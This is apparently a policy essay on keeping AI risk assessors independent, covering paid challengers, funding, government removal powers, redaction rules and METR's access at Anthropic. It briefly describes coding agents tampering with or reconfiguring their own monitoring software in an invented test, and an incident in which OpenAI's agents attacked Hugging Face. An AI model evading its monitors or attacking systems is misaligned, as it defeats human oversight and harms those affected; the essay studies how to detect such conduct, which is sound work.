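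Other international bodies handle members' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and the amounts and conditions of its funding. They consider disclosure alone insufficient, so they also want a standing committee with recusal rules.

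The dispute grew in September, when the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Ahmed's report on the panel's ties to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers cannot learn from a general acknowledgement which members have which ties, or who will step back from which decisions. The panel has 40 members, so it can recuse several from a topic and still have plenty left. For example, a member whose institute depended on an investor in OpenAI could have stayed out of the panel's September brief on the breach by OpenAI's agents.

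The July critique also came with disclosures that one of its writers, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the outlet that published it had received grants from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures are useful because readers can check whether the panel's report gives the amounts.

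## Paying someone to challenge the findings

A team can declare every interest, recuse everyone who has one, and still publish a wrong conclusion because its members share a blind spot. An assessor can pay a challenger to look for such mistakes. The challenger holds a standing adversarial function, which is a permanent, funded role whose duty is to find faults and bias in the assessor's own work, preferably before publication.

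The challenger's role differs from some more familiar checks. A peer reviewer reads a finished draft and advises the authors, but usually sees no raw data and cannot make them act on the advice. A red team looks for ways the AI system fails, while a challenger looks for flaws in the assessment, for instance by checking whether the report includes the red team's worst results. An appeals process lets the assessed company contest a finding, but the company has no reason to contest one that is too favourable.

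### The challenger's powers

| Part of the role | Working rule |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The board appoints the challenger for a single four-year term and sets the pay; the chief executive has no say in either |
| Budget | 4% of the assessor's spending, fixed for the whole term |
| Evidence | Everything the authors have, including raw logs, discarded test runs and correspondence with the developer |
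| Choice of reports | The challenger's own |
| Deadline | Ten working days after receiving a complete draft |
| Answer | The authors reply to every point in writing within five working days |
| Delay | One extension of five working days, for a specific error that could change a conclusion |
| Dissent | The assessor publishes it with the report, and may remove only what it would have to remove from the report itself |

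At an assessor that spends $10 million a year, 4% is $400,000. If the challenger costs $250,000 including overheads, the other $150,000 pays for computing and contractors for ten challenges a year, at $15,000 each.

The challenger can delay a report but not veto it, because anyone who won over the challenger could use a veto to suppress a finding. If a report warns of an urgent danger, the assessor should publish it at once and say that the challenge is still under way. The access contract also has to name the challenger, or the developer could refuse to show them confidential evidence.

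An assessor that cannot afford to challenge every report needs a rule for choosing which ones to challenge. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes criteria proposed in 1975 by General Samuel Wilson, a US intelligence official. A paper would normally get a devil's advocate only if it was unusually significant, made clearly controversial judgements, or could do serious damage if it was wrong. These criteria would suit AI assessments too. The challenger should also pick a few reports at random, because authors who know which drafts will be challenged may take care only with those.

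### One draft under challenge

Suppose Tern, the invented nonprofit, now assesses the coding agents that Quillon uses internally. Tern's largest donor still owns Quillon shares. Tern's team gives an agent 400 tasks in which it could tamper with the software that monitors it. An automatic grader flags tampering in 8 runs, or 2%. Tern decided beforehand to call the risk low if the rate was under 5%, so it calls the risk low in its draft.

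The challenger picks 100 of the tasks at random and re-runs them on the same version of the agent. The grader again flags 2% of runs, but the challenger also reads the logs and finds 5 more runs in which the agent changed the monitor's settings, which the grader wasn't built to detect. Repeating the test without reading the logs would have confirmed the draft. The total is now 7 runs in 100, and with so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The challenger can't yet say that the risk is above the threshold, but can say that the draft has no good basis for putting it below.

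Next, the challenger asks how the draft would differ if the donor had bet against Quillon's shares instead of owning them. They list the team's judgement calls, note which way each one leaned, and reverse those that a competent team could have made differently. Tern had left out 20 further runs that ended early. Putting them back adds one case of tampering and only moves the rate from 2.0% to 2.1%. Counting changed settings as tampering, however, could overturn the verdict. So the conclusion depends on one choice, to exclude changed settings, and that choice favoured the donor. This doesn't show that the team meant to favour the donor, because deleted logs may simply have been easier for a grader to detect.

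The challenger also finds a mistake that hurt Quillon. The draft criticises the company for having no alarm for deleted logs, but the records show an alarm that went off every time.

On the eighth day the challenger files a two-page dissent and asks for the extension. The authors use the extra time to reread all 400 original logs and find 26 cases of tampering, or 6.5%. They drop the word "low" and correct the passage about the alarm. They still disagree with the challenger about whether the changed settings, which set off no alarm, belong in the summary. Tern publishes the report, the remaining dissent and the authors' reply together. Quillon saw all three in draft and could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits in general.

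### Experiments on real and assigned dissent

People may not take an objection seriously if they know that someone is paid to make it. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested this in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the experiment she began in 1998, groups of four considered how much to pay the victim in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script every message a participant received. All participants favoured low compensation. Some saw only agreement, while others saw one person argue for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments. Afterwards, participants who had faced the sincere dissenter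 listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original view.

The other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether the advocate's real opinion mattered. It compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one who disagreed with the assigned position and one who agreed with it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in each condition. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others. An advocate who visibly believed the argument did no better than one who didn't, so being asked to play the part was enough to remove the benefit.

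Assigned critics have a better record in research with working managers. This research often compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the laboratory studies and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found that middle managers made better decisions with either technique than by seeking consensus, though they accepted those decisions less readily. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups had to solve a mystery by sharing clues, and reports that groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than those without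 one.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies of managers compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested both kinds of dissent in the same study, on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tended to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

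An assessor should therefore recruit a challenger who already has doubts, such as a researcher who has publicly criticised its methods. In 1983 the Catholic Church ended the devil's advocate's traditional role in declaring saints, but it still did something like this when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of hers, to argue against her, and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

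These experiments provide little evidence about the most useful part of the job, re-running tests and reading log files, because nobody in them did either. In the Tern example, the 5 missed cases are in the logs whatever the challenger believes, and the authors can check them. The challenger's sincerity probably matters more in disputes over wording or how much risk is acceptable.

### The Israeli review unit

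For about fifty years, Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a review department whose job is to argue against the directorate's own assessments. The directorate set it up after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973.

*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes a unit with strong formal powers. Experienced officers wrote papers countering the analysts' conclusions and sent them directly to the head of the directorate and all major decision makers. They also explored disastrous changes that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Kuperwasser reports that analysts thought highly of these officers. He had run the division that the unit criticised, so he knew it well, but he was also describing how well his own side took criticism.

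Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo against the department's view without criticism from senior officers, but few did. Kuperwasser suggests this was because the official assessments already included the analysts' views. People with a full workload may also not volunteer to contradict their colleagues. Either way, a right to dissent may produce little unless it is somebody's job to use it.

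The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Israel again failed to anticipate an attack, this time by Hamas. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) counts the suppression of dissent among the reasons for the failure. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, blames the unit's design. It answered to the head of military intelligence, whose organisation it criticised and who influenced its officers' promotions. It stayed small while the agencies that collect intelligence grew, so its staff checked the analysts' conclusions mainly against evidence the analysts had selected and summarised, instead of the raw material.

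That diagnosis was made in hindsight, but a history of the unit published earlier in 2023 had already described some of the weaknesses. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book by the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that the unit's effectiveness rose and fell with the intelligence chief's trust in its head. Its methods strained relations with the analysts, who could then leave it out of the discussions where they formed their assessments. It also had trouble challenging arguments that the analysts had not stated clearly. An AI assessor can avoid that last problem by requiring authors to write down each conclusion, the evidence for it and what would change their minds.

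One failure, even a catastrophic one, can't show that the unit was useless, because nobody has counted the errors it prevented. The history judges the unit more by whether it created competition over how to interpret the evidence than by whether its forecasts came true. That is a reasonable standard for a challenger, but an organisation can still ignore a unit that meets it.

### The Health Effects Institute

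The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies what air pollution does to people. Since 1980 it has received its core funding in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, which often hope for opposite answers. One committee chooses and oversees the research. A separate review committee, whose members have no part in choosing or overseeing studies, examines the results of every major study, so nobody has to decide which ones deserve a challenge. It writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the report.

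The institute's best-known challenge was to a study it had not commissioned. Harvard's Six Cities study followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. It reported in 1993 that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. When the EPA relied on the study to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised their participants confidentiality, so Harvard instead asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

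A team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, got the full records. It checked the data for errors, reproduced the original analysis and then tried many alternative models. In 2000 it published an estimate of 28%. The team still found a link with pollution, but it was stronger among people with less education.

This is close to what an AI assessor would need, since the evidence was confidential and the people affected by the result distrusted those who had produced it. Neither the regulator nor the industry controlled the institute alone, which helped. But the reanalysis took about three years, and most AI models would be obsolete by then. It also didn't satisfy every critic, and a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the data in 2013.

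### What AI assessors do now

AI assessors have adopted parts of this function more readily than the whole. They send drafts to outside readers and review the documents of the companies they assess. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, together with critical reviews by METR and Anthropic's stress-testing team. An assessor's report should also be challenged this way, with the reviewers' objections printed beside it.

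Most proposals for AI would have someone outside the assessor challenge its findings, as Kalkar and colleagues would with their reserve for repeat tests. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how good audits are. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would be better at detecting a pattern of bad work than at catching a single bad draft, because it would usually review audits after publication.

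Parallel assessments are further along. Anthropic has METR and Accenture working inside the company, OpenAI has signed up four assessors, and the AI Evaluator Forum has asked companies in a letter to let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ. Assessors can check each other's findings only if some of them answer the same question. If one studies biology and another studies cyberattacks, neither report is challenged.

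The benefit also depends on how differently the assessors work. If two assessors each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same prompts and the same grader, the figure could be close to 30%. They should therefore choose their methods separately, test the same version of the model and submit their conclusions to a third party before comparing them. When the conclusions differ, someone has to work out why. Kalkar and colleagues note that bodies to settle disputes in this field are still at an early stage.

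Assessors can sometimes settle a dispute themselves through an adversarial collaboration, in which opposing sides agree on a test before they see the result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (Isch, 2026) covers scholars who had completed one. The most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem, without a clear winner. The sample did not include scholars whose collaborations broke down, so the study cannot show how often the method fails.

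### How a challenge goes wrong

*Ritual objection.* Managers tend to prefer a challenger who changes nothing. After the 1973 war the head of US intelligence, William Colby, also wanted a built-in challenge to the consensus. His staff spent most of a year on a proposal, with options ranging from an occasional challenger to a whole new office. Marchio reports that the staff found managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have an impact. Officials also objected that a role-player drifts towards extreme positions and that many papers had tight deadlines. General Wilson's criteria were the compromise, and Marchio found no record that Colby acted on them. An assessor can publish how many challenges it ran each year and how many changed a conclusion. If the second number stays at zero, the board could plant a known error in a draft and see whether the challenger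 finds it.

The Israeli unit shows that direct access to decision makers doesn't protect a challenger whose career depends on the person under criticism. Limiting the challenger to a single term means they don't have to worry about renewal, but they may still want a promotion, so they should not expect to move into a job that the chief executive controls.

A challenger who examines only one kind of finding can bias an assessor's work even if every correction is right. Suppose an assessor makes 20 harsh findings and 20 mild ones, and two of each are wrong. The challenger examines only the harsh ones, because those are the ones developers complain about, and corrects both errors. The two remaining errors both favour developers. The challenger should examine similar numbers of both kinds and publish the totals.

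A well-known case of one-sided challenge began in 1976, when the US government let outside teams compete with its own analysts in assessing Soviet military power. Two of the teams, on missile accuracy and air defence, worked constructively and without publicity. The third, on Soviet objectives, produced what Marchio calls a lengthy polemic aimed at discrediting the analysts, and someone promptly leaked it to help the campaign against détente. Critics of détente had pressed for the exercise. People who want a particular answer should not order the challenge or choose the challenger.

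Challenging the findings takes time and can delay a report even when everyone behaves well. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer than those using dialectical inquiry. Schweiger and colleagues found that practice reduced the time needed, which favours a permanent challenger over a new one for each report. A developer may also welcome delay, especially shortly before a launch, so it should not be allowed to request an extension on the challenger's behalf.

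An assessed company could quote a published dissent misleadingly. Quillon, for example, could announce that "Tern's own reviewer disputes the report" when the reviewer disputed only the summary. Keeping the dissent secret would be worse, because a leak would make it look suppressed. To reduce the risk of misuse, the dissent can begin by listing the main conclusions the challenger accepts, and the access contract can require the company to link to the authors' reply whenever it quotes the dissent publicly.

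### An internal unit or a rotating outsider

An internal challenger knows the assessor's tools, can start before the draft is finished and already has permission to see confidential evidence. These are large advantages when a report is due in two weeks. But the challenger also knows the authors personally, and after a few years probably shares most of their assumptions. Richard Shryock, who led the US reviews of intelligence failures in the 1970s, thought a different perspective mattered more in a challenger than expert knowledge.

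An outside team that changes every two or three years brings that perspective, but each new team needs time to learn the systems, and the developer has to share confidential information with more people. The best-qualified outsiders mostly work for other assessors, which may be competing for the same grants and contracts. They could be too harsh on a rival, or too gentle if they expect the rival to review them next.

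An assessor with $10 million a year can afford both an internal challenger and some work by an outside team. The internal challenger could review eight drafts a year within the ten-day limit. The outside team could use the remaining $30,000 to repeat part of one or two published assessments and check what the internal challenger had missed. The board would choose the team and draw the reports by lot. An assessor with five employees can't spare anyone for the role, but it could share a challenger with several others of its size, provided that none of them can dismiss the person alone.

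## Pressure through government power and access to models

A government that can dismiss an assessor's director, or a developer that can cut off its access to models, can put pressure on the assessor without funding it. The assessor may give way even if it keeps to its funding cap, protects its board, discloses its conflicts and pays a critic.

Governments can put pressure on an assessor in several ways. A legislature can cut a public assessor's budget, a minister can leave its top post empty, and a licensing agency can suspend a private assessor. Officials can classify a finding, sometimes with good reason if it concerns biological weapons, or insist on approving a report before publication. A developer's main power is to grant, narrow or end access to its models and records.

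### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, lost its first director-general under pressure from its largest contributor. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led it since 1997. In May 2000 the OPCW's member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a term that would end in May 2005.

In late January 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, began trying to remove Bustani. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, describes a quiet approach to Brazil, followed by a no-confidence motion in the organisation's Executive Council. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, well short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions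 didn't count, the votes of fewer than half the delegations present were enough to remove him.

The two sides disagreed about why. The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging money, threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, and offering inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq despite members' objections. Bustani said the United States had imposed a budget too small for the planned work and wanted "somebody more obedient". An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed. According to the State Department, the organisation could afford only 55% of that year's planned inspections, so other members had reason to take such a threat seriously.

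Some of the complaints about his management may have been fair. A funding cap would have made little difference either way, since a 20% limit would have reduced the US share by two percentage points. The dues were also compulsory, but that protects an assessor only if somebody can enforce payment, which is easy enough with a company and very hard with a large state.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which decided it in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003). The OPCW argued that its head was not a "staff member" with a right to appeal, and that the dismissal was a political decision beyond the tribunal's reach. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that a limited term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting the appointing body end it at will would expose officials to "pressures and to political change".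 Grave misconduct could justify dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body. The judges set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his salary to May 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages, compared with the €1 million he had asked for.

Bustani's legal victory was clear, but it came roughly fifteen months too late to matter to the OPCW. He had not asked for his job back, and the organisation, rather than the state that had campaigned against him, paid the damages.

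An assessor's founding documents can do better by delaying the dismissal until after the hearing. They should list the permitted grounds, name the court or tribunal that hears the case, and require the votes of two-thirds of the members present, not just two-thirds of those voting. In 2002, that last rule alone would have required 66 votes instead of the 48 that sufficed. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, added a clause naming the tribunal to its director-general's contract in 1999, after noticing the omission.

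### Line-by-line approval of climate summaries

Governments can also influence a report without removing anyone. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write the full report, which can exceed a thousand pages, and governments accept it as a whole without rewriting it. But governments approve the most widely read part, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line, in a meeting with the authors that usually lasts about a week. Delegates work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors can refuse any wording that contradicts the full report.

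These rules make it much easier to delete a true statement than to insert a false one. At a 2014 session in Berlin on cutting emissions, governments removed figures that showed emissions by countries' income group. Robert Stavins, an economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text summarising his chapter. He suggested that the "Summary for Policymakers" be called a summary *by* policymakers. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

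The procedure gives the findings authority, because a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss them at the next climate negotiation. Few AI assessors have comparable authority. But an AI summary that needed the consent of every country with a large AI industry would probably lose its most useful comparisons first, and it might be out of date before the delegates finished approving it.

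If an AI assessor needs governments' endorsement, it can publish the full report first and limit their approval to the summary. It should also publish the authors' draft of the summary, so readers can see what government delegates removed. It also helps to set a deadline, so that the authors' version stands if governments haven't agreed within ten days.

### US federal agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

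The tribunal in Bustani's case treated a fixed term as protection against dismissal at will, but the US Supreme Court has rejected that kind of protection for federal regulators. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held by six votes to three that Congress cannot limit the President to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) "for cause", meaning for specified reasons such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that courts had at first applied broadly to protect members of other federal boards. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), says the President can now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

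Chief Justice Roberts left some room for exceptions. He accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, and an AI assessor does not closely resemble either.

A federal AI assessor that licensed other assessors, ordered tests or fined developers would closely resemble the FTC. Even if its nine members had staggered nine-year terms, which would normally keep any one person from appointing a majority within four years, the President could now dismiss five of them at once. A body that only did and published research would have a better argument that it holds no executive power, though it might have to win that argument in court while its director's job was in doubt.

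Calling the assessor a private nonprofit would not necessarily protect it from government pressure. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is legally a nonprofit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated its members as government officers and struck down a rule that made them unusually hard to remove.

*Slaughter* concerns the President's power over federal officials, so it doesn't directly affect a private assessor or a state-licensed IVO. That favours designs like the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, in which private firms do the audits and an agency oversees them. Each firm's contract should let it publish its audits no matter who runs the agency. The President could still install an agency head who stopped commissioning audits, but would find it harder to suppress finished ones.

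### Government AI institutes in 2025 and 2026

The British and American AI institutes have little formal independence because both sit inside government departments. Ministers and officials have changed the institutes' research topics more visibly than their conclusions.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department asked the center to look for security weaknesses and malign influence in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That second task requires the center to help defend the interests abroad of the American companies it is supposed to examine.

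The American institute was renamed again in 2026. It also has no permanent leader, and its staff report informally to the White House. This matters because an acting head is easier to replace than a confirmed one, and informal reporting leaves few documents to inspect later.

None of this is evidence that either institute changed a test result. An elected government is also entitled to have its experts work on cyberattacks instead of bias. But a minister who can set the agenda overnight can drop a subject just as it becomes embarrassing, and outsiders can't request a report that was never written. A public institute could reduce this risk by publishing a two-year work programme and explaining every change in writing. It could also publish a list of all completed tests, including any that officials have withheld.

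### How access shapes findings

A developer can influence a finding without disputing it by limiting the time and computing that testers get. Suppose a coding agent tampers with its monitoring software once in every 2,000 runs on average, and testers can complete 200 runs a day. The chance of seeing at least one case in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*.

| Access | Runs | Chance of seeing any tampering |
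|---|---|---|
| Nine days with a third of the tokens needed | 600 | 26% |
| Nine days with all the tokens needed | 1,800 | 59% |
| Eleven weeks with all the tokens needed | 15,400 | More than 99.9% |

Testers with the shortest access would probably report, truthfully, that they saw no tampering, and readers might find that more reassuring than they should. When testers see no failures in *n* runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 600 runs, that is one in 200, or ten times the actual rate in this example. A report should give this upper limit next to the result, along with the number of days and tokens the testers had asked for.

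Free tokens make an assessor depend on developers for more than its assessments. METR uses the access and tokens that companies provide for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. A developer that stopped supplying them after a critical report could therefore slow work that had nothing to do with that developer.

Confidentiality terms affect who can check an assessment. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The system covers its funding, its relationships with AI labs and access to unreleased models. These limits are sensible, since developers would hardly share secrets without them, but a colleague outside the silo can't challenge a conclusion drawn inside it. The contract should therefore give at least one reviewer who didn't work on the assessment the same clearance as the assessors.

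An assessor's hope of being invited back is harder to write rules about. In its early 2026 pilot with four companies, METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Without any company having to ask, it also set what it calls a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, partly to keep good relationships with the companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

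METR had much deeper access in its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the embedded METR team as six people with company hardware and desks, and notes that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

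The terms still let Anthropic redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

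That is a respectable reason, and it may well be the real one for a company worried about the pace of AI. But a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would give the same reason. Because Anthropic alone decided which material the reason covered, outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped a competitor.

The redactions matter because the visible evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Its benchmark analysis gave 1.9, while other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To narrow that range, a reader has to trust METR's reading of documents that Anthropic withheld.

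METR did use its independence. Its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is more useful than a general note that redactions exist, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

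A right to disclose redactions should also cover evidence that a company leaves out of its own report from the start, because the company then has nothing to redact. In its 2025 pilot review, METR saw drafts with and without the redactions and could comment on the difference. In an updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

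Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are talking about "auditing" before there is a settled science to audit against. An accountant can vouch for confidential books because people agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so an assessor's verdict on secret evidence depends much more on personal judgement. This is a strong argument for publishing the evidence wherever possible, but it doesn't settle what to do when publication would speed up a dangerous race.

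### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who answer their questions. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. METR published its findings in late August.

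OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and that it did not link the dismissals to contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

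The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

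Korbak's account and OpenAI's are partly compatible. An employee whose job is to talk to an assessor can still break a rule about what to share, and a company can enforce such a rule sincerely or as a pretext. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing the specific allegations. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, so it did not abandon outside assessment, though critics find the terms narrower than its earlier promise.

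The uncertainty itself is a problem for the next assessor, though, because employees who don't know which disclosure led to a colleague losing their job will probably share less, whatever OpenAI intended. The assessor may never notice, because employees will still come to interviews but be more careful about what they volunteer. There had already been doubts about how much the assessors could see. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI citing reports that the company might have limited METR and Redwood Research's independent audit of the incident.

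Access agreements can reduce this fear by naming the employees who may speak to the assessor and listing what they may share without approval. When a question falls outside the list, the employee should be able to get a written decision within a day or two on whether they may answer it. The agreement should also require the developer to tell the assessor if it disciplines one of these employees, and to give its reasons to an outside lawyer. The developer could still dismiss people who actually leaked secrets.

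### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Dependence it leaves or creates | Position among AI assessors at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written publication rights | Vetoes over conclusions | The developer can decline to renew | In use |
| Advance agreement on redactions | Selective removal of evidence | Whoever settles disputes | Partly in use |
| "Insufficient evidence" as a finding | Reassuring verdicts after poor access | Readers who must act on it | In use |
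| Several host countries | Closure or gagging by one government | Permission to share data across borders | Available to borrow from other fields |
| Access guaranteed by law | Refusal or withdrawal by the developer | The government that grants and enforces the right | Available to borrow from bank supervision; the EU has a version |

An assessment body should first secure written publication rights, which are the easiest remedy. These should include the right to disclose that an assessment took place, since a developer that can withdraw without disclosure can hide an unwelcome assessment. A right to publish conclusions is much less useful without some control over redactions, as METR's autumn report shows.

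The assessor and the developer should agree on redaction rules before anyone knows what the assessor will find. The rules could always allow redaction of passwords, exploit code and training methods, but never of the conclusions, the number of redactions or the list of refused requests. An outside arbiter could decide on any other redaction, and needs security clearance and a fee that neither side can withhold. The assessor could also rank its evidence by importance before showing the developer a draft, so that it couldn't quietly play down evidence that was later redacted.

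An assessor can report "insufficient evidence" without anyone's permission. METR did something close to this in May 2026, when it found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the staff survey's sample size, questions and framing, and was careful to judge the argument without declaring the models dangerous. A developer facing a bad result might prefer this verdict and withhold data to get it, so regulators and customers have to treat it as a failure to pass. Assessors also need a separate label for conclusions that rest mainly on evidence the public cannot see. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would belong under that label, since METR had seen the evidence but its readers had not.

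These terms fit into a short access contract:

> The developer provides the agreed access for 24 months and may end it early only for a serious security breach that the arbiter confirms. The assessor publishes its conclusions without needing approval. It gives the arbiter a ranked list of its evidence before the developer sees a draft. The developer has ten working days to request redactions, and the arbiter settles disputes within five more. The report gives the number of ranked items that the developer redacted or refused to provide. If access ends for any reason, the assessor may publish the date and the developer's explanation.

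Operating from several countries protects an assessor mainly against pressure from governments. It could set up legally separate organisations in, for example, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, each with its own reserve and the right to publish the shared findings. If one government closed its local office or barred the staff from speaking, the others could still publish. This is expensive for a small nonprofit, and developers may refuse to let confidential evidence leave the country. It also doesn't protect against a single dominant payer or host. The OPCW had well over a hundred member states and still lost its director because of pressure from one of them. A frontier developer's home government may also control the model access that every branch needs.

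A legal guarantee of access is the only remedy here that stops a developer from refusing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges, who quotes the comparison, objects that METR has neither enough staff nor any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The objection about authority is correct because bank supervisors get their access from the law, and a bank can't revoke it after a bad examination.

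This remedy also creates the most serious new dependence, because a government that can force a developer to give access to its models can usually decide who gets it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission also appoints, renews and can dismiss the members of its expert panel. In the United States, after *Slaughter*, the President could probably fire the head of an agency that granted access at will. An assessor that gained access this way could escape the developer's control but come under the control of a politician who wants the developer to succeed or fail.

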